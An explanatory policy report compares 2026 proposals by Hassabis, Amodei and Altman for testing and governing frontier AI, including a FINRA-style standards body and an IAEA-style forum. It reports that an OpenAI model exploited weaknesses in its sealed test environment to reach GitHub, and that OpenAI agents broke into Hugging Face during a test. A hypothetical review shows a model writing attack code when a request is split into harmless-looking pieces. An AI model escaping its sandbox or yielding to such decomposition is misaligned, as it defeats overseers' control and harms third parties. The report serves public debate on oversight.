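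Sky News also attributes a three- to five-year timeline to Hassabis, without specifying what he expected at the end of it. He probably meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which he described in July as "probably only a few short years away". Amodei's forecast at the lunch was shorter, at one to two years. The difference matters for the choice of regulator because a body that begins with voluntary tests and gains legal force later needs time to mature, and it would have hardly any on Amodei's forecast. Hassabis gave a shorter estimate for some dangers, telling Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have advanced cyber capabilities and pose graver biological and nuclear threats.

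The reports attribute the terms on the chip trade to Amodei alone. In his July essay, Hassabis complains of an intense commercial and geopolitical race but doesn't mention chips or China. He was concerned with whether outsiders could trust what a laboratory reported about its own models. Amodei's plan would exclude Chinese developers, while Hassabis's would let them submit models for testing alongside Google's.

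### The design of July 2026

The standards body would first decide which models to examine by choosing benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and setting a threshold on them. A model above the threshold would count as "frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei wanted to set the threshold by the computing power used in training, because regulators can estimate that before a model exists, while they can measure ability only once there is a model to test. But a test of ability catches models that became powerful with little computing power, for example through distillation, and that a limit on computing power might miss. Such a test also gives developers a reason to tune a model to score just under the threshold. Hassabis expects them to want to score above it, because he thinks the designation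 would carry prestige. That may be true of a young company looking for investors, but an established laboratory in a hurry has less to gain from the designation.

The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical descriptions of their models, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. It would test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories (government research centres) where national security is involved. It would also test for deception and for attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards. Finally, it would check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and a record of the model's reasoning that people can read.

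At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own "held-out" tests and keep them secret. A developer who knows the questions can train a model on them, and the score then reflects that training more than the model's general ability. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter and dropping any that had become too easy to show differences between models. Outside auditors would help run the assessments and develop new ones.

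Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would compete with the labs for staff. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up most of the board. He had in mind winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and other experts of similar standing, along with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

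Labs would initially submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already set the same period for voluntary government testing, so the plan would not ask the labs for more time. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis did not specify who would decide when the assessment had met that standard. This matters because labs that dislike compulsory tests could keep finding reasons to extend the voluntary phase.

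The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) connects this with "Plan A", a proposal by several influential researchers for countries to delay superintelligence together. Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, so a body under federal supervision could help. The slowdown is the most ambitious part of the essay, but Hassabis gave it only half a sentence. He did not explain who would call a slowdown, how anyone would check that the labs were observing it, or what would happen if a foreign lab ignored it.

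### From submission to release

In a hypothetical review, a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. The model scores above the threshold on the current benchmarks, and the developer gives the standards body access to it on 30 January.

For the next few weeks, specialists ask the model to break into practice networks and to help with dangerous biological work. They also give it long tasks as an agent and check whether it hides anything it has done. It passes every test but one. When a user splits a cyberattack into small, harmless-looking requests, the model writes working attack code. The testers report this to the developer, who improves the safeguards and sends the model back.

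If the repaired model passes, the developer releases it on 1 March as planned. If it fails again while the scheme is still voluntary, the developer can postpone the release, limit it to a few trusted customers or go ahead anyway. The body could only object, though the government might issue an order like the one of 12 June. Under the compulsory scheme, the developer could not deploy the model in the United States until it passed. The developer could perhaps still launch it elsewhere, because Hassabis's requirement covers only the American market.

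If the model passes and an outsider finds another way around its safeguards in April, the developer and the body would work together on a fix. This is feasible if the model runs on the developer's servers. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its test before release has to catch nearly everything.

Hassabis did not define a failing score, provide for an appeal, or explain what would happen if the testers needed more than 30 days. A founding charter could settle these details, but Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department in June was largely about the lack of such rules.

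A harder problem is that the review begins only when a developer wants to release a model. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a powerful OpenAI model that misbehaved during internal testing. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, and one named GitHub, a public website that it could not reach from its sealed-off test environment. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment, then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

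### Why brokers have to obey FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation. Its president told Congress that the federal government did not create it and appoints none of its board members or staff (Cook, 2023, *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets*). FINRA and its predecessors have regulated brokers since 1939. At the end of 2024, it oversaw 3,249 firms and 634,508 representatives (InvestmentNews, *FINRA remains under pressure*). It writes rules for these firms, inspects them, monitors their trading, and fines or expels those that break the rules.

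A private body can do all this because the law gives brokers little choice but to join. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* bars registered brokers from trading most securities unless they belong to a registered securities association. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. Expulsion from FINRA can therefore put a firm out of business. The U.S. Code also requires such an association to be able to enforce the law and its own rules against its members.

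The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in turn. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it carries out about 40 inspections and reviews of the organisation a year. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can eventually appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts. The AI body would start with much less:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's body in its voluntary stage |
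|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Labs decide whether to submit models |
| Penalties | Fines, restrictions, expulsion | None proposed |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | None proposed |
| Funding | Fees from members and users of its services | Mostly industry |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Majority independent |

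The AI body would resemble FINRA in its funding and its board, but would lack the legal authority that makes FINRA effective. The SEC could not simply grant it that authority, because Congress gave the SEC power over the securities business, and an AI model is not a security even if its developer sells shares. A compulsory test for every frontier model on the American market would probably need a new law. Amodei also wanted a law, but he proposed an aviation-style government regulator with the power to block models.

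At a House hearing in March 2026, lawmakers from both parties asked whether FINRA should exist at all, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*. Lisa McClain, a Republican from Michigan, complained that FINRA had "grown far beyond" the role Congress intended. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions off the market would surely face the same complaint, and Congress could answer it more easily if Congress had granted that power itself.

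### Can the labs pay their own examiner?

Kahn reports that other technology executives supported the plan, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

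The events of June help explain their support. Axios reported that OpenAI had agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model at launch to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid what happened to Anthropic. A known 30-day procedure is better for business than a sudden order on a Friday afternoon. The scheme would also start out voluntary, so companies could praise it at little risk, and none of these remarks committed a company to accept a failing result.

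Critics objected that the labs would pay for their own examination. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap", and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation was not viable. There is some support for these objections in FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply properly.

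In the first year that FINRA could label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG, a consultancy, reviewed that year and found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has a commercial interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that were also available to FINRA.

The usual defence is that outsiders control the board. FINRA has more public governors than industry governors, and its *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) says the public governors may have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer. This limits the industry's votes but does less to limit its financial influence. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms and can afford to lose one. There are only a few frontier labs, and if one withdrew its contribution after a bad result, the body might have to dismiss testers.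 Rivalry would partly offset this pressure, since each lab would object to an easy pass for a competitor, but all of them would benefit from an easier test.

The most detailed advice came on 23 July from three former officials and researchers writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compared the arrangement to credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They supported a body of this kind but wanted to divide its work:

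- **Definitions.** Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested".
- **Equipment.** The labs would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators could compare results.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would test the models. The CFR authors suggested pairing the security expertise of the research organisation RAND with the civil-rights expertise of a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

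This would remove the worst of the conflict, because a lab that pays for computers has less influence than one that pays for the work of defining "safe". The difficulty is finding the rest of the money, and the CFR paper does not name a source. The paper also calls for labs to commit funding and access for several years at once, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that labs use only internally, which would cover a case like the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment.

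Their doubts about measurement affect the plan's compulsory stage more than Hassabis acknowledged. They argued that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, that benchmarks become too easy, that uncertainties go unreported, and that a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They would certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring, and treat early results as provisional. Provisional results are not firm enough to decide whether a model may enter the American market, because developers could challenge every failure and the public could not rely on a pass.

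Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the safety organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. He told Kahn's newsletter that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) makes a similar case to the leaders who were at Évian. The demand for a roadmap is the most useful of the criticisms, because a fixed date for compulsory tests, or a list of conditions that a public official must judge, would fill the largest gap in the essay without changing the rest.

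Funding the tests with taxes would avoid the labs' influence but introduce the government's. The Commerce Department already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had dropped its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, therefore preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, drew the opposite lesson from finance, that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The two positions could be combined if an independent body ran the tests and a public authority bound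 by law decided how to act on the results.

### How other countries would join

Hassabis wanted the rules to apply to every frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. He hoped other governments would build shared international standards on the American ones, but he did not set out a procedure for them to join or reserve seats for them on the board. At the lunch he had spoken of close cooperation among democracies, but under his July proposal that cooperation would be arranged after the United States had begun.

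ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* asks why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The plan's only incentive is access to the American market, though it could be a strong one. Kahn compares the body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on medicines many other countries' regulators rely on in practice. A laboratory in Paris or Seoul that wants American customers would have to pass the test, and its own government might then see little point in repeating it.

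The incentive does not affect developers that have no American sales to lose. Kahn points out that a government could develop a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it for sale. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights would also be hard to influence, even if the US government barred American firms from hosting the model.

Companies that do want to sell in the United States object to the power the standards would give American firms. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards is a way for those firms to become "unassailable" in other countries. Mistral competes with them and would have reason to say this of almost any American standard, but he has a point. If the labs help write the first tests, they will tend to test for dangers they have studied and safeguards they already have, and smaller companies will have to catch up on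 both.

Nguyen and colleagues expected governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They recommended reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. The United States would give up little, since it could keep the chair and the majority, and the design would be closer to what Hassabis had asked for at Évian.

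### What became of the plan in Washington

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026, and that he had heard "very positive" things from the administration. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was examining the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it.

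Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and technology companies tired of improvised orders. It remained unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what exactly the SEC would do.

Officials had sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models and set off a fall in AI-related shares. Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue against regulation, blaming its success on America "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. He had just praised Hassabis's plan, which would eventually make approval compulsory, so he probably supported only the voluntary part.

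The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information, which published its report under the headline *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. There is no known later news of the body, and it does not appear to have existed by early December 2026.

By then the White House had taken another route. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force agreed on first deadlines with the companies in the September accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and they set dates in January for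 control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Hassabis had also wanted outside auditors, but they would have assisted a common body that ran its own tests. Under the December arrangement the companies hire the auditors themselves, which creates the conflict of interest that the CFR piece had compared to credit ratings.

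## Altman's alternative: an international forum and wide access

At the Évian lunch, Sam Altman asked the leaders for an international forum on AI standards and said people everywhere should be able to use advanced models once safeguards existed. Two weeks later, in a Financial Times article, he proposed that the United States lead the forum and that access to the models depend on following its rules. This position was closer to Amodei's than the one in his speech.

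### What Altman told the leaders

In the remarks OpenAI released, Altman said the forum would set "globally accepted standards for testing", supply impartial expert analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give governments a place to cooperate, Newsday reported. He did not say who would sit on it, who would pay for it, or whether its standards would be binding.

Such a forum could be useful even without legal powers, because it could provide common tests. Without them, testers in London and Tokyo might examine the same model with different tasks and get different results, and neither government could tell whether the model or the test was responsible. The forum could also provide impartial analysis. Washington and Anthropic disagreed that week about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and the allies who had lost access had no neutral international body to ask.

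Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*. He said technologists have no "special wisdom about humanity", so the citizens of free countries should make the rules. He expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. His plea required nothing of OpenAI unless a government wrote a rule, but the company later supported specific legislation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four Californian bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to back.

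Altman also warned of a threat "more insidious" than the technical ones, Sky News reported. He feared that the real risks of AI would become an excuse for concentrating power in a few hands. Once guardrails were in place, he said, "we must err toward human liberty" and let people work out for themselves how to use the technology. He added, according to Axios, that OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law, though it appreciated the sovereignty of the democracies in the room. This meant he could not guarantee the wide access he favoured. If the Commerce Department told OpenAI to cut off foreigners, the company would have to comply, as Anthropic had after the order against it five days earlier.

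### How far he opposed the coalition

Reporters disagreed about whether Altman was for or against the US-led coalition, and his quoted words support neither account. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that all three executives called for the coalition, and compared it to a NATO for AI. Sky News reported that Altman rejected Amodei's call to control access and isolate China.

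PYMNTS merged two proposals. The terms on chips and China came from a source describing Amodei's remarks, while the only institution PYMNTS quotes Altman as requesting is an international forum. The Sky News version conflicts with an OpenAI official's statement to Semafor that Altman was the first chief executive to speak. Unless he spoke again later, he cannot have been answering what Amodei said at the table. He may well have had Amodei's published views in mind, and his warning about concentrated power fits them, but he did not mention Amodei, China or chips in any of his published remarks from the lunch.

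The two companies hardly differed over American leadership. Lehane put the United States in the lead and told reporters that leaders from other countries had acknowledged that it "certainly could play the lead role", The Next Web reported. Quartz overstated this by taking it to mean that they did not dispute American primacy. A leader can accept that the United States could lead without agreeing that it should, or on what terms. Only Carney's agreement has support from sources outside OpenAI. Lehane also gave the allies a reason to go along, saying in remarks reported by Axios that standards would be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

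Altman and Amodei did differ over who should have the models by default. Amodei would start with a closed group of democracies and admit others that met its conditions, while Altman would start with safeguards and then let everybody in. Altman put the point more sharply in August on a podcast hosted by David Senra, where he criticised people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* plausibly connects the remark with Amodei. It also reports that Altman thinks governments should not regulate AI, which is implausible because he had asked governments for rules in both June and July.

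### The Financial Times article

In an article published on 1 July, Altman kept the common standards and expert analysis from his speech. But the forum was now "US-led", a term missing from the released remarks. He also replaced the venue for cooperation with a body that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

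In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic translation of the article, Altman (2026) proposed that countries join the forum by following the rules it adopts. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification in return for dependable access to advanced systems. Government representatives and independent technical experts would sit on the forum, which would also supervise the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. Altman thought the countries at Évian would make a good starting point. He warned that without global safety standards, the only option left would be severe restrictions, perhaps with each country acting alone.

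Suppose that Kenya, whose leader attended the lunch, joins the forum, and a hospital company in Nairobi wants a frontier model to search its network for weaknesses. After an auditor checks the company's security and its control over who uses the account, the company receives a certificate and then the model. If Kenya's government later breaks a forum rule, the company could lose the model through no fault of its own. Altman did not say who would decide this or whether the company could appeal.

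Altman's scheme is a form of structured access, which Amodei had also requested, but their conditions differ. Altman's concern safety, so an undemocratic government could in principle meet them, while Amodei's also cover how a government treats its citizens and whom it supplies with chips. Still, denying models to countries outside the forum is hard to reconcile with Altman's wish that everyone on Earth should benefit, since people do not choose whether their government joins.

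OpenAI wanted American law to come first. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described a sequence in which California, New York and Illinois pass similar laws, Congress turns them into a national standard, and the United States builds an international framework on that standard. The order makes sense because a country that has not adopted any rules is badly placed to lead others in keeping them. But it is also slow, and in September Lehane was still urging Congress to act before it adjourned.

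OpenAI was less consistent about China. In May, Lehane told reporters that a US-led body could include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested starting by linking the Commerce Department's AI testing centre with other countries' safety institutes. At Évian he spoke of a forum for democratic countries. Altman left China out of his July article, but said in September that shared testing standards between the United States and China alone would be "a wonderful accomplishment" (Ma, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, 2026). OpenAI may have emphasised democracies in June to suit its audience. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

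### The comparison with the atomic agency

Altman cited aviation safety, financial rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents. He had already made the nuclear comparison in February, when he told a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, able to respond quickly as circumstances change, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

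The IAEA is an independent organisation linked to the United Nations, founded under a treaty that took effect in 1957. It inspects countries mostly under separate agreements with each one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign such an agreement covering all its nuclear material. The country declares what material it has and where it is. Inspectors then visit, compare the records with their own measurements, take samples, and leave seals and cameras that would reveal any removal between visits. Most countries have also accepted a protocol that gives inspectors access to places outside the declared sites. The agency cannot punish anyone, but if its board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council.

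Altman's analogy is strongest on the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. He likewise offered access to AI in return for keeping rules. He was also right that the IAEA began during the Cold War, which is fair evidence that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology.

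The analogy is weaker on what inspectors would check. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Anthropic had warned in June that training runs are easy to conceal. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because inspectors can count them, but the inspectors would still have to find out what the chips are computing.

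The nuclear treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept limited inspections voluntarily. The most dangerous AI work happens in the leading countries, so an agency on the same terms would audit a hospital in Nairobi but not OpenAI's training runs. Altman wanted the forum to supervise the labs, which would take more than the nuclear precedent provides. The forum would also need a legal basis, since he proposed no treaty, and perhaps a leader other than the United States. A board of 35 countries governs the IAEA, and the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to join an agency under American leadership.

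The agency was also slow to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and the treaty that made full inspections compulsory took effect more than sixteen years later, whereas Altman expected astonishingly powerful systems in one or two years.

### Who should have the strongest models

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) argued that either a handful of companies will hold power through superintelligence or power will be spread among people. He wanted as many people as possible to have general AI. On this view, restricting access is itself dangerous, because those who keep the best models for themselves gain an advantage that nobody else can check.

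The strongest practical argument for wide access is that the people who maintain hospitals, power grids and open-source software live in every country, and they cannot repair weaknesses with a model they are not allowed to use. The order of 12 June stopped foreign hospitals and utilities from scanning their systems with Mythos, but it did not stop attackers from using other models. Lehane expected models from around the world, including open ones, to come close to today's best models anyway. He cited his colleague Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited time in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have anything similar. Allied defenders lose some of that time if a government denies them access.

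Altman also argued from OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, an early language model. The company hesitated to release its weights in 2019, and Altman now calls that worry misplaced. OpenAI concluded that society learns to live with AI by using each generation as it arrives. But the experience with GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, is poor evidence about a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

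A better argument for restricting access is that defence does not always catch up. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, though its customers may take months to install the fix. But a single group with the right help could release a new pathogen, and there may be no countermeasure for a long time. Altman himself called for countermeasures that work against any pathogen, but until they exist, a developer who gives everyone a model with advanced biological skills is relying on its safeguards never failing. Wide access also gives competitors more of a model's answers to train their own models on, a practice known as distillation that both OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about.

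Altman conceded part of this in April. He wrote that OpenAI should be cautious while it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in, and that it might sometimes have to trade some of users' freedom for resilience. In line with this, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Cyber only to vetted security teams, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. The two companies' practices therefore differ less than their chief executives' speeches. Early access for vetted defenders in many countries addresses most of the worry about cyberattacks, and dangerous biological skills justify tighter limits for longer. Neither risk justifies a ban by nationality, which blocks legitimate foreign users such as a hospital in Lyon without stopping criminals in the United States.

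Wide access also spreads power less than Altman suggests. An OpenAI account lets its holder use a model, but the company can close the account, and the US government can order it to. Only users who have a model's weights keep control of it. OpenAI has released two models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and neither is among its strongest.

By September, Altman wanted limits on training as well as release. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Two months earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Nine days before the lunch, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, had already called for an international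 organisation with the power to slow AI development when necessary, as ThePrint reported. Altman did not mention that power in his published remarks from Évian, and common tests of finished models would not provide it.

Altman also told the Council that no country should use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". Two days earlier, OpenAI had called on the United States to lead an international coalition on standards, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible if leading means convening the meetings and drafting the first tests, but not if it means deciding who gets the models.

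### The three plans side by side

In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis's to FINRA and Altman's to the IAEA. It found that all three men wanted American leadership and independent tests before release. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, also found that they disagreed mainly about how much power the government should have. The Axios comparison is useful but slightly misleading, because an aviation-style regulator works within one country and Altman's forum would work between countries, so a government could adopt both. The table draws on the lunch and on what each man or his company published around that time.

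| | Amodei's coalition | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep democracies ahead and reduce misuse of AI | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities | Set common safety standards and widen access |
| Leader | United States, according to reports of the lunch | United States | United States, explicitly from July |
| Members | Democracies that share chips and reject AI-powered repression | An American body at first, with standards that other governments could build on | Countries that keep the rules, and certified companies within them |
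| Treatment of China | No chips, and no entry without political change | Chinese labs could submit models | No position in the July article; OpenAI was open to Chinese membership in May |
| Power to block a release | Yes, through national regulators | None at first; later, a compulsory test for the US market | None proposed in July; the forum controls access |
| Role of the labs | Submit to outside tests and report incidents | Pay most of the costs, help write the first tests and submit models | Supply the models and accept the forum's supervision |

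## Canada's endorsement and the Financial Stability Board model

Carney is the only foreign leader reporters named as accepting American leadership of an AI coalition. The remark, if he made it, committed Canada to very little. In the same two weeks, he warned audiences at home and in Europe against depending on American AI. At the lunch he also reportedly compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he used to chair and no single country leads. By September his government was promoting a similar board for AI.

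### What Carney agreed to

The original CNBC report by Nicol-Schwarz (2026) cited two anonymous sources as saying that Carney agreed the United States "could lead" an AI coalition. "Could" implies only that the United States is able to lead, and perhaps that Canada would not object. It does not specify who would join, what the coalition would do or what limits it would put on its leader.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. The Next Web wrote in its headline that "Canada said yes", although the article kept the word "could". Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO and Tech Executives Call for US AI Coalition* replaced "could" with "should", reporting that Carney agreed the United States should lead. Quartz wrote more cautiously that he had "signaled openness", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

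Neither Carney nor his office is known to have confirmed this publicly. His closing press conference at Évian probably came too early for the question, since he told reporters there that he would have more conversations with Trump that day (Gowling, 2026, *No official meeting with Trump at G7 summit*). The Office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) put collective security and critical minerals first in its summary of the summit.

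Carney had, however, publicly supported common rules. In a discussion in Dublin on 13 June, he called it "an imperative" to share defences, have common standards and not release very powerful models "before others are ready", CTV News reported. His agreement at the lunch that democracies should work together on AI was therefore consistent with his earlier position. Only his reported acceptance of American leadership was new, and it is not attributed to a named source.

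Nobody reported that Carney accepted Amodei's terms on the chip trade. He also showed no sign later of wanting to isolate China, since he discussed AI with Xi Jinping in November and called for governments to coordinate AI oversight.

### Canada's search for alternatives

On 4 June, before the order of 12 June, Carney's government published "AI for All", a strategy to reduce Canada's reliance on the American technology giants and treat AI as critical infrastructure like energy and defence, as Djuric (2026) reported in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*. The strategy proposed that "aligned democracies" pool their research, talent, computing power and government purchasing to create a "credible alternative" to the companies that dominate the market. Carney's reason was that foreign companies could tilt the market against Canadian ones while Canada "lacks the leverage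 to push back", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

Under the strategy, Canada would build its most important capabilities at home "whenever possible" and otherwise work with trusted allies or buy what was on the market, rather than aim for self-sufficiency. The government also planned to take equity stakes in promising Canadian AI firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* states that the 2025 budget had proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public computing infrastructure. This would help university researchers a good deal, but it would not pay for a competitor to Anthropic or OpenAI, because the largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each.

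Under the strategy, the government also wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12% in 2025. This target works against independence, at least at first, because if the best tools remain American, wider use will leave more of the economy exposed to a decision in Washington.

In a lecture at Trinity College Dublin two days before the G7 summit opened, Carney listed "unhindered access to AI" among the requirements of modern sovereignty, along with semiconductors, critical minerals and vaccines. He did not mention the export order, issued the day before, but he addressed it the next day. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing so if it accepted the situation and didn't "build out and diversify". He added that it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on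 new Anthropic AI*).

He wanted "redundancy" in the language models that countries use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*). For example, a power company that scans its network for flaws with an American model would keep a second model ready from a developer in another country. The second model might find fewer flaws, but the company could keep working if it suddenly lost access to the first.

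### Whether Canada can support American leadership and hedge against it

The strongest argument that the two policies are consistent is that they cover different things. The American leadership that Carney reportedly accepted would apply to writing common rules, while diversification applies to whose models Canada buys. A country can follow American safety tests and still use a model from Toronto or Paris that has passed them.

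Canada also has a practical reason to want the United States in charge of the rules. The laboratories whose models worry other governments are mostly American, and only the American government can compel them to test a model or delay its release. A coalition of middle powers could write good standards but could not enforce them on Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. An alternative supplier would make American leadership less risky for Canada, which could object to a bad rule without fear of losing every advanced model it uses.

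In his Dublin lecture, Carney had called this approach "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems, formed with partners who share enough common ground. He mentioned working on AI with India and Australia and on critical minerals with the G7. The closest parallel is defence, where few people would see a contradiction between Canada's membership of NATO, whose strongest member is the United States, and its participation in the EU's joint programme for buying weapons, which it was the first non-European country to join.

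The argument holds for the narrow remark that CNBC reported, but not for every version of the coalition. If the United States offered access to its models only to countries that bought American systems, Canada would have to choose. Amodei's chip terms could force a similar choice, because a supply chain shared among democracies would still depend on American chip designers, and a Canadian supercomputer built with American chips would only partly protect Canada from American export controls. Carney said on 14 June that no country could rely on "one set of institutions, one grouping, one country" for answers, in remarks quoted in paNOW's *Ahead of G7, Carney says no one country, institution to characterize new* (2026). That position would be hard to reconcile with a coalition whose leader could cut off the other members at will.

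Aidan Gomez of Cohere sat beside Carney at the lunch. The next day, he acknowledged the American lead but said that a democracy should also hold second place, which he thought was not yet the case, according to *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026). On this view, a second strong developer among the democracies would strengthen the coalition as well as protect its members from the United States. Gomez's company would obviously benefit from Canada's policy, but his conclusion does follow if the aim is to stay ahead of China.

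### How the FSB works

OpenAI was the only source for Carney's comparison at the time, but he made a similar one in public three months later, so the company's account is probably right. But the comparison was with Altman's forum, not the coalition Amodei wanted.

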